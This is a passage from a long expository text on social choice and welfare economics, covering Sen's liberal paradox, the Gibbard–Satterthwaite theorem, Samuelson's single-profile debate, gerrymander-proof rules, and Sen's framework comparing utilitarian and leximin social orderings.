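| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Whether Prude or nobody reads it is Prude's own affair, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's own affair, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so society must also rank "Prude" above "Lewd", which makes the ranking circular.

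The general proof has the same form. Let Ann decide between x and y, and Ben between z and w. Suppose Ann ranks the four alternatives w, x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, w, x, and everyone else prefers w to x and y to z. The social ordering must then rank x above y by Ann's right, y above z by unanimity, z above w by Ben's right, and w above x by unanimity, which is a circle. If the two personal pairs share an alternative, as in the case of the book, one unanimous preference is enough to complete the circle.

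Knowing how strongly Prude and Lewd feel would not resolve the conflict, because the conditions depend only on who prefers what. Suppose Prude's welfare is 10 if nobody reads the book, 4 if he reads it and 0 if Lewd does, while Lewd's is 10 if Prude reads it, 6 if he reads it himself and 0 if nobody does. Total welfare is then 14 if Prude reads it, 10 if nobody does and 6 if Lewd does, so a utilitarian would override Prude's right not to read it. With other numbers that fit the same preferences, the total could be highest if nobody reads it, and a utilitarian would then override Lewd's right to read it. The total can never be highest if Lewd reads it, because both men would rather Prude read it.

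Many critics replied that people may trade their rights. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account, in which the two men sign a contract that Prude alone will read the book. Each uses his liberty by signing, and both prefer the result to what would happen without a contract. But each has a reason to cheat, because Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. Sen answered that enforcing such a contract would require checking what people read in private, which a liberal has reason to oppose. Letting people trade their rights also changes the condition, since a right then counts only until its holder gives it up.

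Another reply is to leave meddlesome preferences out of the count. Lewd might respect Prude's wish not to read the book and insist only on his own right to read it. He could not then consistently ask society to act on his preference that Prude read it instead. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that one person with this self-restraint is enough to remove the conflict. An essay from INET, the Institute for New Economic Thinking, points out that nobody can identify meddlesome preferences from the rankings alone. If the three outcomes were sites for a bridge, the table would look the same without either man meddling.

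The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights limit what society may choose and do not belong in a social ranking. Once Prude has decided not to read the book and Lewd has decided to read it, society has nothing left to rank. This protects both men's liberty but gives up unanimity, because Lewd reads the book although both would rather Prude read it.

Defining freedom differently does not necessarily avoid the paradox. On the republican account, people are free if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with them, and List (2004) shows in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this account faces a version of the same paradox. The paradox suggests that a society needs to know what the alternatives are, and it challenges the idea that every preference should count on every question, but it does not support the claim that an acceptable social ordering needs utility.

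### Voters who misreport their rankings

Borda said his method was only for honest men. In 1973 Gibbard proved that almost every voting rule is vulnerable to dishonest voting, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. A voter *manipulates* a rule if she submits a false ranking and gets a winner she prefers to the one her true ranking would produce. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do this. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from any profile of rankings, without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, under which the same person's favourite always wins.

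The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Three voters rank four candidates, and the places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points:

- Voter 1 ranks them B, A, C, D.
- Voter 2 ranks them A, B, C, D.
- Voter 3 ranks them C, A, B, D.

| Voter 1's ballot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: B, A, C, D | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| False: B, D, C, A | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Voter 1 makes B win by moving A from second place to last. Voter 2 could respond in the same way by submitting A, D, C, B. A and C would then tie for first with 8 points each, although voters 1 and 2 both rank C third.

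Gibbard derived his theorem from Arrow's. In outline, suppose x wins under a strategyproof rule, and one voter changes her ranking without moving x below anything it was above. Then x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If she originally preferred y to x, she could have gained by falsely submitting the new ranking. If she originally preferred x to y, she still does, so someone with the new ranking could gain by submitting the old one. In both cases the rule would not be strategyproof.

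It follows that if x can win at all, it wins whenever everyone ranks it first. It also follows that z cannot win if everyone prefers x to z. Otherwise, we could move x to the top of every ballot and z would still win, which contradicts the first result.

We can now derive a social ordering from the rule. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and rank the winner higher. Rearranging the alternatives below them doesn't change the winner, so this ordering satisfies IIA. To check for cycles, we move x, y and z to the top of every ballot in the same way. If x wins, it still wins after z drops to third place on each ballot, so x ranks above y. By the same argument, x ranks above z. One of any three alternatives always beats the other two, which rules out cycles. The ordering also respects unanimity, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.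 Since the rule's actual winner always comes first in this ordering, the dictator's favourite always wins.

#### Asking for utilities instead

Asking voters for amounts of utility does not avoid the problem, because a voter can gain by misreporting hers. In the example of three voters whose happiness came to 13 for A, 15 for B and 9 for C, voter 1 gets 10 from A and 9 from B. If she claims that B is worth nothing to her, B's reported total falls to 6 and A wins. She gains 1, while the true total falls by 2.

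No other way of using reported utilities would remove the temptation to vote strategically, because Gibbard's 1973 result covers ballots of every kind. If the other voters' ballots are fixed, the remaining voter can bring about any winner in some set by varying her own ballot, and a strategyproof rule must select the one she likes best in that set. If she has no ties, this depends only on her ranking. We can therefore change the strengths of her preferences, and then those of each other voter in turn, without changing the winner. Even if voters report utilities, a strategyproof rule of this kind can use only their rankings, so it must again be a dictatorship.

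Chance makes more rules possible, and in 1977 Gibbard considered rules that use rankings to assign each alternative a probability of winning. Brandl (2015) reports in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that the strategyproof rules which never select an alternative when everyone prefers another are the *random dictatorships*. The fairest of these draws one ballot at random, with equal chances for everyone, and selects its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn.

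The argument about favourites does not carry over to rules that use chance. A voter's choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C depends on how much she likes B, not just on where she ranks it. Aanund Hylland therefore studied rules that ask people for their full von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. He proved in 1980 that if such a rule is strategyproof and selects any alternative that everyone ranks first, it is a random dictatorship, which ignores most of what people report. In the example with totals of 13, 15 and 9, each alternative is one voter's favourite, so giving each voter an equal chance of being the dictator yields an expected total of about 12.3, while choosing B would give 15. If voters may rank alternatives as tied, the only rules that qualify are slightly looser versions of random dictatorship.

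*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends Gibbard's conclusion to rules that assign probabilities to whole sets of alternatives. A more promising way to avoid this conclusion is to restrict what people may prefer. Suppose the number of voters is odd and some alternative always beats every other by a majority, as the median temperature did for the three flatmates. Selecting that alternative is strategyproof, because anyone who prefers another alternative y to the winner already votes for y against it. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, proves that for such profiles, the only strategyproof rules that allow every alternative to win are this one, dictatorships and random mixtures of them.

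These theorems concern how a society can obtain information, not whether the information matters. If everyone reported their welfare honestly, or an observer could measure it without asking, adding it up would still produce a social ordering. A returning officer has only the ballots, but a planner in Pearce's kindergarten might learn about the children from their doctors.

#### Rules that produce a whole ranking

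The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that choose one winner. Extending it to rules that produce a full social ordering requires an assumption about which social rankings a voter prefers. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, February 2026) assumes that voters want the social ranking to disagree with their own about as few pairs of alternatives as possible. The *Kemeny rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, selects the ranking with the fewest such disagreements across all voters.

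Lederer gives an example with four alternatives and five voters, whose rankings are abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny rule returns dabc, which disagrees with these rankings about 3, 3, 1, 4 and 2 pairs of alternatives, for a total of 13. If the fourth voter submits cbda instead of bcda, the rule returns cdab. That ranking disagrees with her true one about three pairs rather than four, so she gains by misreporting her ranking.

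Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule both treats voters equally and respects unanimity if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters. The same holds for four alternatives if the number of voters is a multiple of four. A computer found the proof for the smallest cases, and a separate proof checker verified the theorem. Lederer's shortest proof of the core result involves about 200 profiles.

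The impossibility does not hold with three alternatives, where the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, or with four alternatives and three or five voters, where other suitable rules exist. It also requires a stronger condition than the absence of a dictator, because some strategyproof rules give voters unequal power without making anyone a dictator. Finally, the result depends on counting every pair equally. A voter who cares mainly about which alternative comes first might prefer a ranking that disagrees with hers about more pairs.

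### Samuelson's single profile

While Gibbard and Satterthwaite were extending Arrow's theorem to voting, Samuelson still denied that it applied to welfare economics. Arrow had written in his book that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function". Samuelson replied in 1967 that Bergson needed only one profile, the one describing people's actual preferences: "It could be any one, but it is only one." IIA constrains how social orderings for different profiles relate to each other, so it has no effect when there is only one profile, and Arrow's proof, which relies on it, does not work.

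In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, proved an impossibility theorem for a single profile. They replaced IIA with *neutrality*, which requires society to rank x against y the same way as z against w whenever every person does. They also assumed that the profile is varied enough that every possible pattern of rankings over three alternatives occurs somewhere in it. Under these assumptions, any social ordering that respects unanimity has a dictator.

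Samuelson used a diagram to show how quickly this follows for two people. To illustrate with numbers, suppose alternative x gives them utilities of 5 and 5, c gives them 7 and 2, and d gives them 8 and 3. These numbers only record who prefers what. The first person prefers both c and d to x, and the second prefers x to both, so by neutrality society must rank c and d the same way relative to x. It cannot tie them both with x, because then c would tie with d, although both people prefer d. If society ranks c and d above x, it sides with the first person, and neutrality makes it do so in every other conflict, so the first person is a dictator. If it ranks them below x, the second person is a dictator by the same reasoning.

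Samuelson objected that neutrality blocks any compromise in dividing things up. Suppose one person has 100 chocolates, a second has none, and each wants as many as possible. Suppose also that it would be better to give the second person one chocolate, or 50. The first person opposes that transfer and the second favours it, and the same is true of a transfer of all 100, so neutrality implies that giving the second person everything must also be an improvement. Samuelson wrote that one need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

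The economist David Mayston had made the same point in 1974 with a life-and-death example. Suppose a society thinks it right to save one person from starving at a cost of £1 to another. Neutrality then requires it to let the second person starve if this would give the first an extra £1. Robert Pollak, who restated the single-profile theorem in 1979, gave the example of a jury. If some group of jurors can choose the foreman against the wishes of the others, then under neutrality the same group can also convict the defendant against the other jurors' wishes.

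#### Did the theorems refute Bergson's approach?

Parks concluded that a Bergson function must either compare people's utilities or have a dictator, and most social choice theorists agreed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, deny that these are the only options. The theorists had argued that neutrality just means that only people's rankings count. But Bergson and Samuelson's formula changes whenever we relabel utilities, to keep the social ranking the same. Parks kept the formula fixed when utilities were relabeled, which introduced neutrality.

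A society can rank divisions of the chocolates by the smaller of the two shares. Among divisions of all 100, this ranking puts 50 each first. It never places one division above another that both people prefer, it has no dictator, and it uses no measure of how much either person enjoys chocolate. It violates neutrality because it depends on how many chocolates each person has as well as on their preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that Kemp and Ng confused measuring goods with measuring utility when they objected to a similar example of Samuelson's.

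Rankings of many alternatives also contain information that neutrality ignores. Mayston argued with Kemp and Ng over an example in which one person ranks four alternatives x, z, w, y and a second ranks them w, y, x, z. The first person prefers x to y and z to w, and the second has the opposite preference about each pair. By neutrality, if society ties x with y, it must also tie z with w. But both people prefer x to z and w to y, so if society ties x with y, it must rank w above z. Mayston thought this made sense. The first person places z and w between x and y, while the second places x and y between w and z, so the rankings alone give information about the relative strength of preferences.

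Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Samuelson was right that the theorems did not refute his approach, but that his argument about the number of profiles missed the point. Sen observed that if the one profile can be any profile, Samuelson in effect has a rule for all of them but declines to impose conditions that link them. Samuelson also praised IIA for years while attacking neutrality, although IIA has almost the same effect in Arrow's proof, where it spreads power over one pair to every pair. He did not clearly reject IIA for welfare economics until 1987, when he wrote that third states of the world can "force themselves legitimately into our binary choices".

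The biblical judgment of Solomon, which INET discusses, illustrates how a third alternative can matter. Two women claim the same child, and Solomon must decide who gets custody. The real mother would rather give the child up than see it killed, whereas the other woman would rather see it killed than let her rival have it. They would disagree about custody in the same way whatever they thought of killing the child, but Solomon can tell from their preferences about that third outcome which of them should have the child.

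Arrow eventually agreed with much of this. In 1967 he wrote that IIA was "stricter than desirable", and in 1983 he accepted that Bergson functions without a dictator exist. Other economists continued for longer to believe, mistakenly, that Arrow had disproved Bergson's function. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend published by National Academies Press, Samuelson guessed that this belief was one reason Bergson never won a Nobel Prize.

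Fleurbaey and Mongin do not think this vindicates the welfare economics of the time. Bergson and Samuelson left the form of their function so open that nobody could use it to choose a policy. Fleurbaey and Mongin's defence shows that rankings can support a social ordering without a dictator, provided someone supplies a principle for dividing goods. They also see no initial reason to prefer escaping Arrow's theorem by comparing utilities over escaping it by looking beyond the two alternatives in question.

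### Electoral districts and expected utility

Some conflicts remain even when everyone's preferences over lotteries are known. In July 2026 the economist John Mori proved one about gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to influence a result. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) studies rules that a society applies twice, first to combine preferences within each district and then to combine the districts' preferences, weighting each district by its population. A rule is gerrymander-proof if the final result never depends on the boundaries.

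Mori also requires the rule to respect unanimity, treat people equally and treat alternatives equally. The last requirement, which is much weaker than Kemp and Ng's neutrality, means only that if two alternatives swap places in everyone's preferences, they swap places in society's. With rankings alone, no gerrymander-proof rule meets these conditions if there are at least four alternatives and an unlimited supply of possible voters. When people have vNM preferences, the impossibility arises with just three alternatives.

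Under relative utilitarianism, which sets everyone's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1, the result of a two-stage count can depend on how people are divided into districts. Suppose Ann gives x, z and y the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, Cal gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, and Ben is indifferent between all three. In a direct count, all three alternatives tie. If Ann and Ben share a district, it adopts Ann's preferences, because Ben has none of his own. The second stage counts those preferences twice, so x wins. If Ben and Cal share a district instead, y wins.

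There is a short proof if we strengthen unanimity so that society must prefer x to y whenever someone does and nobody prefers y to x. Let Ann care only about getting x, Ben care only about getting y, and Cal be indifferent between all options. Let r be the preferences of a district containing Ann and Ben. Since Cal is indifferent, society's preferences are also r. If Ann shares a district with Cal instead, that district adopts Ann's preferences, and society must combine Ann's, Ben's and a second copy of Ann's. A gerrymander-proof rule must again return r.

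We can group the first two members of this new profile into a district. Their district has preferences r, so the rule must return r when two people have preferences r and the third has Ann's. But if r ranks x and y equally, the two people with preferences r are indifferent between them and the third prefers x, so society must prefer x, which contradicts r. If r does not rank x and y equally, we can find two lotteries that r ranks equally and Ann does not, and the same contradiction follows. This argument does not require the rule to treat people or alternatives equally.

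Richer information about each person's utility is therefore not enough to avoid every impossibility result. But vNM preferences do not give people's utilities a common unit, so a district that reports only its preferences cannot show how much its residents care in total. With comparable utilities, it could report an average. Ann and Ben's district would then give x, z and y averages of 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Doubling these averages and adding Cal's utilities gives each alternative a total of 1, the same tie as before. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson used a condition of this kind in 1984 to characterise several utilitarian rules, and Mori notes that their framework, unlike his own, allows comparisons of utility between people.

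## Sen's framework for putting utility back in, 1970 to 1980

Arrow's rules take in preference orders and nothing else, so they make no use of the knowledge that one person would lose her life and another a toy. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen proposed a more general kind of rule, the *social welfare functional*, which assigns a social ordering to every profile of utility functions. Each person now contributes a number for every alternative instead of a ranking. Suppose a planner has these numbers for Ann and Ben:

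| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Taken at face value, the numbers mean that Ben is four and a half times as well off as Ann under x, which no planner could know. Sen therefore added a condition of *informational invariance*. The theorist decides which profiles carry the same information, and the rule must give those profiles the same social ordering. As Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999), a comparison of utilities then has meaning only if it is true in all the equivalent profiles or false in all of them.

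### Four kinds of utility information

Theorists specify which profiles are equivalent by listing the changes to the numbers that make no difference. The longer the list, the less information a rule can use. In the table, φ is any increasing function, a is any number and b is any positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number may differ from person to person.

| Information | Permitted change to a utility u | Ann under x, y, z | Ben under x, y, z |
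|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | | 2, 3, 6 | 9, 5, 4 |
| Ordinal, no comparison | φᵢ(u) | 1, 50, 51 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aᵢ + bᵢu | 20, 30, 60 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(u) | 2, 30, 33 | 34, 32, 31 |
| Cardinal, comparable units | aᵢ + bu | 14, 16, 22 | 18, 10, 8 |

Arrow allows only ordinal utility, with no comparisons between people, so the only information left is that Ann ranks the alternatives z, y, x and Ben ranks them x, y, z.

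Cardinal utility also preserves the relative sizes of the differences between one person's utility levels. In the example, multiplying Ann's numbers by 10 and subtracting 4 from Ben's leaves Ann's step from y to z three times her step from x to y. But under x she is worse off than Ben in the original numbers and better off in the new ones, so comparing their utility levels has no meaning.

When levels are comparable, any transformation must apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. The function here turns 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 into 2, 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34. It preserves who is better off than whom, but not the relative sizes of gains and losses.

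With comparable units, the reverse is true. For example, doubling everyone's numbers and then adding 10 to Ann's preserves the relative sizes of gains and losses but can change who is better off.

### Why cardinal utility does not help by itself

Arrow's theorem has a counterpart for functionals. It uses a condition that Baccelli calls *welfare independence*, which requires society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if everyone's utilities for x and y are the same in both. When ranking x and y, a functional may therefore use the size of people's utilities for them, but nothing about a third option z. No functional can cover every profile, respect unanimity, avoid a dictator, and satisfy both welfare independence and the invariance condition for ordinal utility without interpersonal comparison.

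Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is equivalent to invariance and welfare independence combined. Suppose each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, but with different utilities. We can apply an increasing function to each person's utilities in the first profile so that the values for x and y match those in the second. By invariance, this doesn't change the social ordering. By welfare independence, society must then rank x and y the same way in both profiles. The social ranking of x and y therefore depends only on how individuals rank them, as IIA requires.

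Sen proved in 1970 that the same thing happens with cardinal utility. Suppose Ann's utilities for x and y are 2 and 3 in one profile and 0 and 100 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 100 and subtracting 200 gives the second. In general, we can turn utilities p and q into p′ and q′ by multiplying by b = (q′ − p′)/(q − p) and adding a = p′ − bp, where b is positive whenever the two pairs are in the same order. If p and q are equal, p′ and q′ must be equal too, and adding p′ − p is enough.

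Rescaling a person's utilities involves two free numbers, a and b, and comparing x with y involves only two of that person's utilities. Because a and b can differ from person to person, we can rescale any profile to match any other on x and y, as long as each person ranks x and y the same way in both profiles. The rule can again depend only on rankings, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.

The rescaling that takes Ann's utilities for x and y from 2 and 3 to 0 and 100 takes her utility for z from 6 to 400, so the step from y to z remains three times the step from x to y. But a rule could use this ratio only by taking her utility for z into account when ranking x and y. Relative utilitarianism does this, so it violates independence and the theorem does not apply to it.

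Using people's utilities for just one further alternative would not be enough. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show this by adapting an argument of Julian Blau's. Suppose there are four alternatives, w, x, y and z, and society's ranking of any three depends only on people's utilities for those three. If two profiles have the same utilities for x and y, we can construct a third that matches the first on x, y and w and the second on x, y and z. Society must rank x and y in the third profile as it does in the first, and also as it does in the second. It therefore ranks them the same way in the first two profiles, so its ranking of x and y depends only on the utilities for those two.

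Sen concluded that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted in Baccelli). If we accept independence, a rule cannot make use of how strongly each person feels when that strength is measured only on the person's own scale. This narrows the claim that rankings carry too little information.

### Two rules that use comparisons

The utilitarian sum needs comparable units. *Maximin*, which ranks alternatives by the utility of whoever is worst off in each, needs comparable levels. The two rules disagree about Ann and Ben:

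| | x | y | z | Social ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 11 | 8 | 10 | x, z, y |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 3 | 4 | z, y, x |

Each rule's ordering can change when the kind of information it needs is missing. With the numbers from the comparable-levels row of the earlier table, the lowest utilities for x, y and z are 2, 30 and 31, so maximin still gives z, y, x. The sums are 36, 62 and 64, so the utilitarian rule ranks x last instead of first. With the numbers from the comparable-units row, the sums are 32, 26 and 30, so the utilitarian ordering is unchanged. The lowest utilities are 14, 10 and 8, which reverses the maximin ordering.

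Maximin ranks (3, 5) and (3, 9) equally, where each pair gives Ann's utility and then Ben's, even though Ben is better off in the second and Ann is no worse off. Sen proposed a refinement called *leximin*. If the worst-off people in two alternatives are equally well off, leximin compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. It therefore ranks (3, 9) above (3, 5).

Economists then looked for conditions that single out one of these rules. Their proofs start from the result that a rule must rank alternatives purely by their lists of utilities if it covers every profile, satisfies welfare independence, and is indifferent between two alternatives whenever each person has the same utility in both. Sen named this view *welfarism*. It simplifies the problem because we can ask whether (2, 9) is better than (6, 4) without asking what the alternatives are.

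Sen rejected this consequence. In an example that d'Aspremont retells in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985), a rich man has utility 10 and a poor man 4, and a redistributive tax would change these to 8 and 7. In a second case, a cheerful motorcyclist has 10 and a gloomy pedestrian 4. If the motorcyclist falls into a ditch, he drops to 8, and the pedestrian enjoys the sight and rises to 7. A welfarist who favours the tax must also rank the accident above a safe ride.

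Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend welfarism by arguing that calling one alternative better when nobody is better off risks recommending "empty gestures". That is a good reason to be indifferent when everyone's utility is unchanged. It is less clear why someone who cares about the source of the pedestrian's pleasure should treat the two cases alike, since somebody gains and somebody loses in each.

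### The sum from comparable units

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the utilitarian sum is the only functional on an unrestricted domain that satisfies four conditions:

- Welfare independence.
- *Strong Pareto*: society is indifferent if everyone's utility is the same in both alternatives, and prefers x to y if x is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging people's utility functions does not change the social ordering.
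- Invariance for comparable units.

For two people, the proof starts with (2, 9) and (6, 5), which have the same total. By invariance, we can subtract 2 from all of Ann's numbers and 5 from all of Ben's, which turns the pairs into (0, 4) and (4, 0). These differ only in who has which number, so by anonymity society is indifferent between them. It must then be indifferent between (2, 9) and (6, 5) as well, and the same method works for any two pairs with equal totals. By strong Pareto, (6, 5) is better than (6, 4), so (2, 9) is also better than (6, 4), and society ranks x above z in the original profile.

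D'Aspremont extends the result to larger groups by changing two people's utilities at a time. He also shows that without anonymity, each person's utility has a weight, and society prefers whichever alternative has the larger weighted sum. The remaining conditions allow one person to have all the weight.

### Leximin from comparable levels

Peter Hammond approached leximin through conflicts between two people. Suppose Ann is worse off than Ben under both x and y, they disagree about which is better, and nobody else is affected. Hammond's equity condition favours Ann, however little she gains and however much Ben loses. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies a strict version of this condition together with welfare independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the argument to Hammond, who acknowledged Steven Strasnick.

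Combined with transitivity, a condition about two people also constrains choices that affect many. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have utilities (1, 10, 10), and the alternative is (2, 5, 5). Equity favours a move from (1, 10, 10) to (1.5, 5, 10), which affects only Ann and Ben, and then a move to (2, 5, 5), which affects only Ann and Cal. By transitivity, Ann's gain of 1 outweighs losses of 5 to each of the others. With smaller steps, the same gain could outweigh such losses to a million people. Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) gives a general form of this result, in which several notions of equity extend from conflicts between two people to the whole society.

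D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. They kept welfare independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, replaced comparable units with comparable levels, and added *separability*, under which the utility of people who are indifferent among all the alternatives has no effect on the social ordering. Under these conditions, either the worse-off person wins every conflict of Hammond's kind or the better-off person does.

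This is because the order of people's levels does not show how much each person gains or loses. Suppose Ann would rise from 1 to 2 while Ben fell from 1,000 to 3. An increasing function applied to both people's levels can turn this into a rise from 1 to 900 for Ann and a fall from 1,000 to 901 for Ben, so that Ann gains 899 and Ben loses 99. The order of the four levels is unchanged, so the rule must favour the same person in both cases. A *minimal equity* condition then leaves only leximin, because it excludes leximax, the mirror-image rule that starts from the best-off person.

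Utilitarianism also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the invariance condition is the only one on the list that separates it from leximin. D'Aspremont later called this conclusion "disturbing", and it is an odd account of a moral disagreement, because a utilitarian and a defender of the worst off can know the same things about Ann and Ben and still disagree about x and z. The theorems show what information each rule requires, but a planner who knows both levels and units still has to choose between the rules.

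Comparing utility levels between people is also a smaller step away from Arrow than it first appears. Gevers and Kevin Roberts found that without separability and minimal equity, the other conditions imply that some fixed position in society is decisive, such as the worst off, the best off or the middle. Society must prefer x to y whenever the person in that position under x is better off than the person in that position under y. This is fairer than dictatorship by a named person, but in such cases the rule still ignores everyone else's gains and losses.

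### Levels and units together

If both levels and units of utility are comparable between people, utilities can only be changed from u to a + bu, with the same a and b for everyone. Roberts proved in 1980 that in this case, apart from ties, a rule that respects unanimity and welfare independence must rank alternatives by average utility plus an adjustment for how people's utilities differ from that average. The adjustment must double if all the differences double.

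One such rule scores an alternative by adding half its average utility to half its lowest utility. For Ann and Ben, x scores 3.75, y scores 3.5 and z scores 4.5, so the ordering is z, x, y. Neither the sum nor maximin gives that ordering.

But the compromise violates separability. Suppose we add Cal, whose utility is the same under every alternative. If that utility is 0, Cal is always the worst off, so the ranking depends only on the averages and x beats z. If it is 100, x scores 19.5 and z about 20.3, so z beats x, even though the choice does not affect Cal. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that with at least three people, separability, strong Pareto, anonymity and minimal equity leave only leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum whenever two sums differ. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that only utilitarianism remains if small changes in utility must not cause jumps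 in the social ranking. Leximin violates this condition because the smallest gain to the worst-off person can outweigh any loss to somebody better off.

Roberts returned to the framework a quarter of a century later and found it restrictive even with this much information. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), he supposes that a society is indifferent between (10, 10) and (8, 14). The framework permits multiplying every number's distance from 10 by the same positive factor. Halving the distances turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), doubling them gives (6, 18), and multiplying them by five gives (0, 30). The society must therefore be indifferent between (10, 10) and all three. Someone who accepts a little inequality for a larger total, but objects more strongly as the inequality grows, cannot express that view in any of these rules.

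### Where the numbers get their meaning

None of these results explains how a planner would find out that Ann's utility is 2 and Ben's is 9. In *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (2001), D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge a "preparation stage" at which an observer chooses comparable utilities that others may not accept. Two utilitarians may agree about everyone's preferences and still disagree about redistribution, because one equates welfare with income and the other with its square root. The theory of functionals gives them no way to settle the dispute, so anyone trying to supply the missing comparisons needs a different kind of argument.

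Roberts found that the preparation stage also brings back information that independence was supposed to exclude. Suppose that choosing x instead of y benefits Ann and harms Ben and Cal, and that Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss, which is larger than Cal's. If the amounts are 5, 4 and 3, y has the higher total utility, but if Ann's gain is 9, x does. The order of the three amounts is the same in both cases, so it does not determine which option has the higher total.

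Suppose some alternative z is better for Ben than y by exactly what Cal loses. Then Ben's step from x up to z equals the combined loss, and we can compare that step with Ann's gain. The numbers for x and y therefore depend on comparisons involving z. Roberts proves that if society may use only how the gains and losses between x and y rank in size, the only rule that meets Arrow's other conditions adds up the utilities of two particular people and ignores everybody else. A theorist who needs third alternatives to construct the utilities has a weaker case for requiring the ranking of x and y to ignore them.

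Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects that the invariance conditions do not define the comparisons they are named after. He cites Isaac Levi's warning that one can accept an invariance condition without accepting the matching view about what can be compared. For example, a utilitarian may think it both meaningful and true that Ann is worse off than Ben, but leave this fact out of the sum because she considers it morally irrelevant, not because nobody could know it.

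#### Real changes and changes of scale

If every number in a profile doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit of measurement. Sen noticed in 1977 that invariance conditions treat the two alike, even when levels and units are both comparable. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, show how this can rule out a reasonable policy. Their society ranks alternatives by the sum of utilities, but gives priority to the worst off if anyone falls below a minimum level. With a minimum of 30, their example runs as follows:

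| | x | y | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | x, by 110 to 100 |
| Everyone's welfare halves | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | y, which is better for the worst off |
| Someone then halves the unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | y, since nobody's welfare has changed |

In the last row the minimum is 60 in the new units, so the policy still favours y. But the utilities are the same as in the first row, so welfare independence requires society to prefer x. The policy violates the condition even though it responds only to real changes in people's welfare.

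Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to attach to each utility function a scale that specifies what its numbers mean. Independence then applies only between profiles that use the same scales, and invariance applies only when the scales change and welfare does not. This allows many more rules because it blocks arguments like the one for the utilitarian sum. That argument involved subtracting 2 from Ann's numbers and 5 from Ben's, then treating (0, 4) and (4, 0) as the same distribution with the names exchanged. If the subtractions only relabel welfare, Ann and Ben now have different scales, and a 4 for her need not represent the same welfare as a 4 for him. In Morreau and Weymark's version, anonymity exchanges people's scales along with their numbers, so it no longer implies a tie between (0, 4) and (4, 0).

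Nebel thinks this remedy leaves it unclear what gives the numbers their meaning. He proposes defining social rules without numbers, directly on how good each alternative is for each person, much as a physicist can speak of an object's mass without choosing between grams and kilograms. A change of unit then leaves the profile unchanged, so the theory needs no invariance condition to neutralise it. A theorist who still requires the social ranking to stay the same when everyone's welfare really doubles is making a claim about what matters, and Nebel thinks one can reasonably reject that claim.

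## What justifies a preference order, the debate since 1957

Nebel's rules start from how good each alternative is for each person, whereas Arrow's start from people's rankings, whatever the grounds for them. A case for Nebel's starting point has five steps:

1. A ranking places x above y without giving any reason for doing so.
2. A person's ranking should affect what society does only if something makes it worth heeding.
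3. What makes it worth heeding is how good x and y are for that person.
4. Welfare therefore comes before the ranking, which matters only as a guide to it.
5. Welfare comes in degrees, so a social ordering should respond to those degrees.

Pearce holds nearly all of this. He thinks that removing experience from a model of social welfare kills the subject "by cutting out its heart". He blames the influence of the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s who held that only statements we can verify by observation have meaning. Samuelson applied a similar test to economics in 1947. Pearce points out that if we take that test literally, it is meaningless to ask whether a person in an experiment has feelings or is a machine that behaves as if it did. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, also wants economists to start from happiness instead of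 preference.

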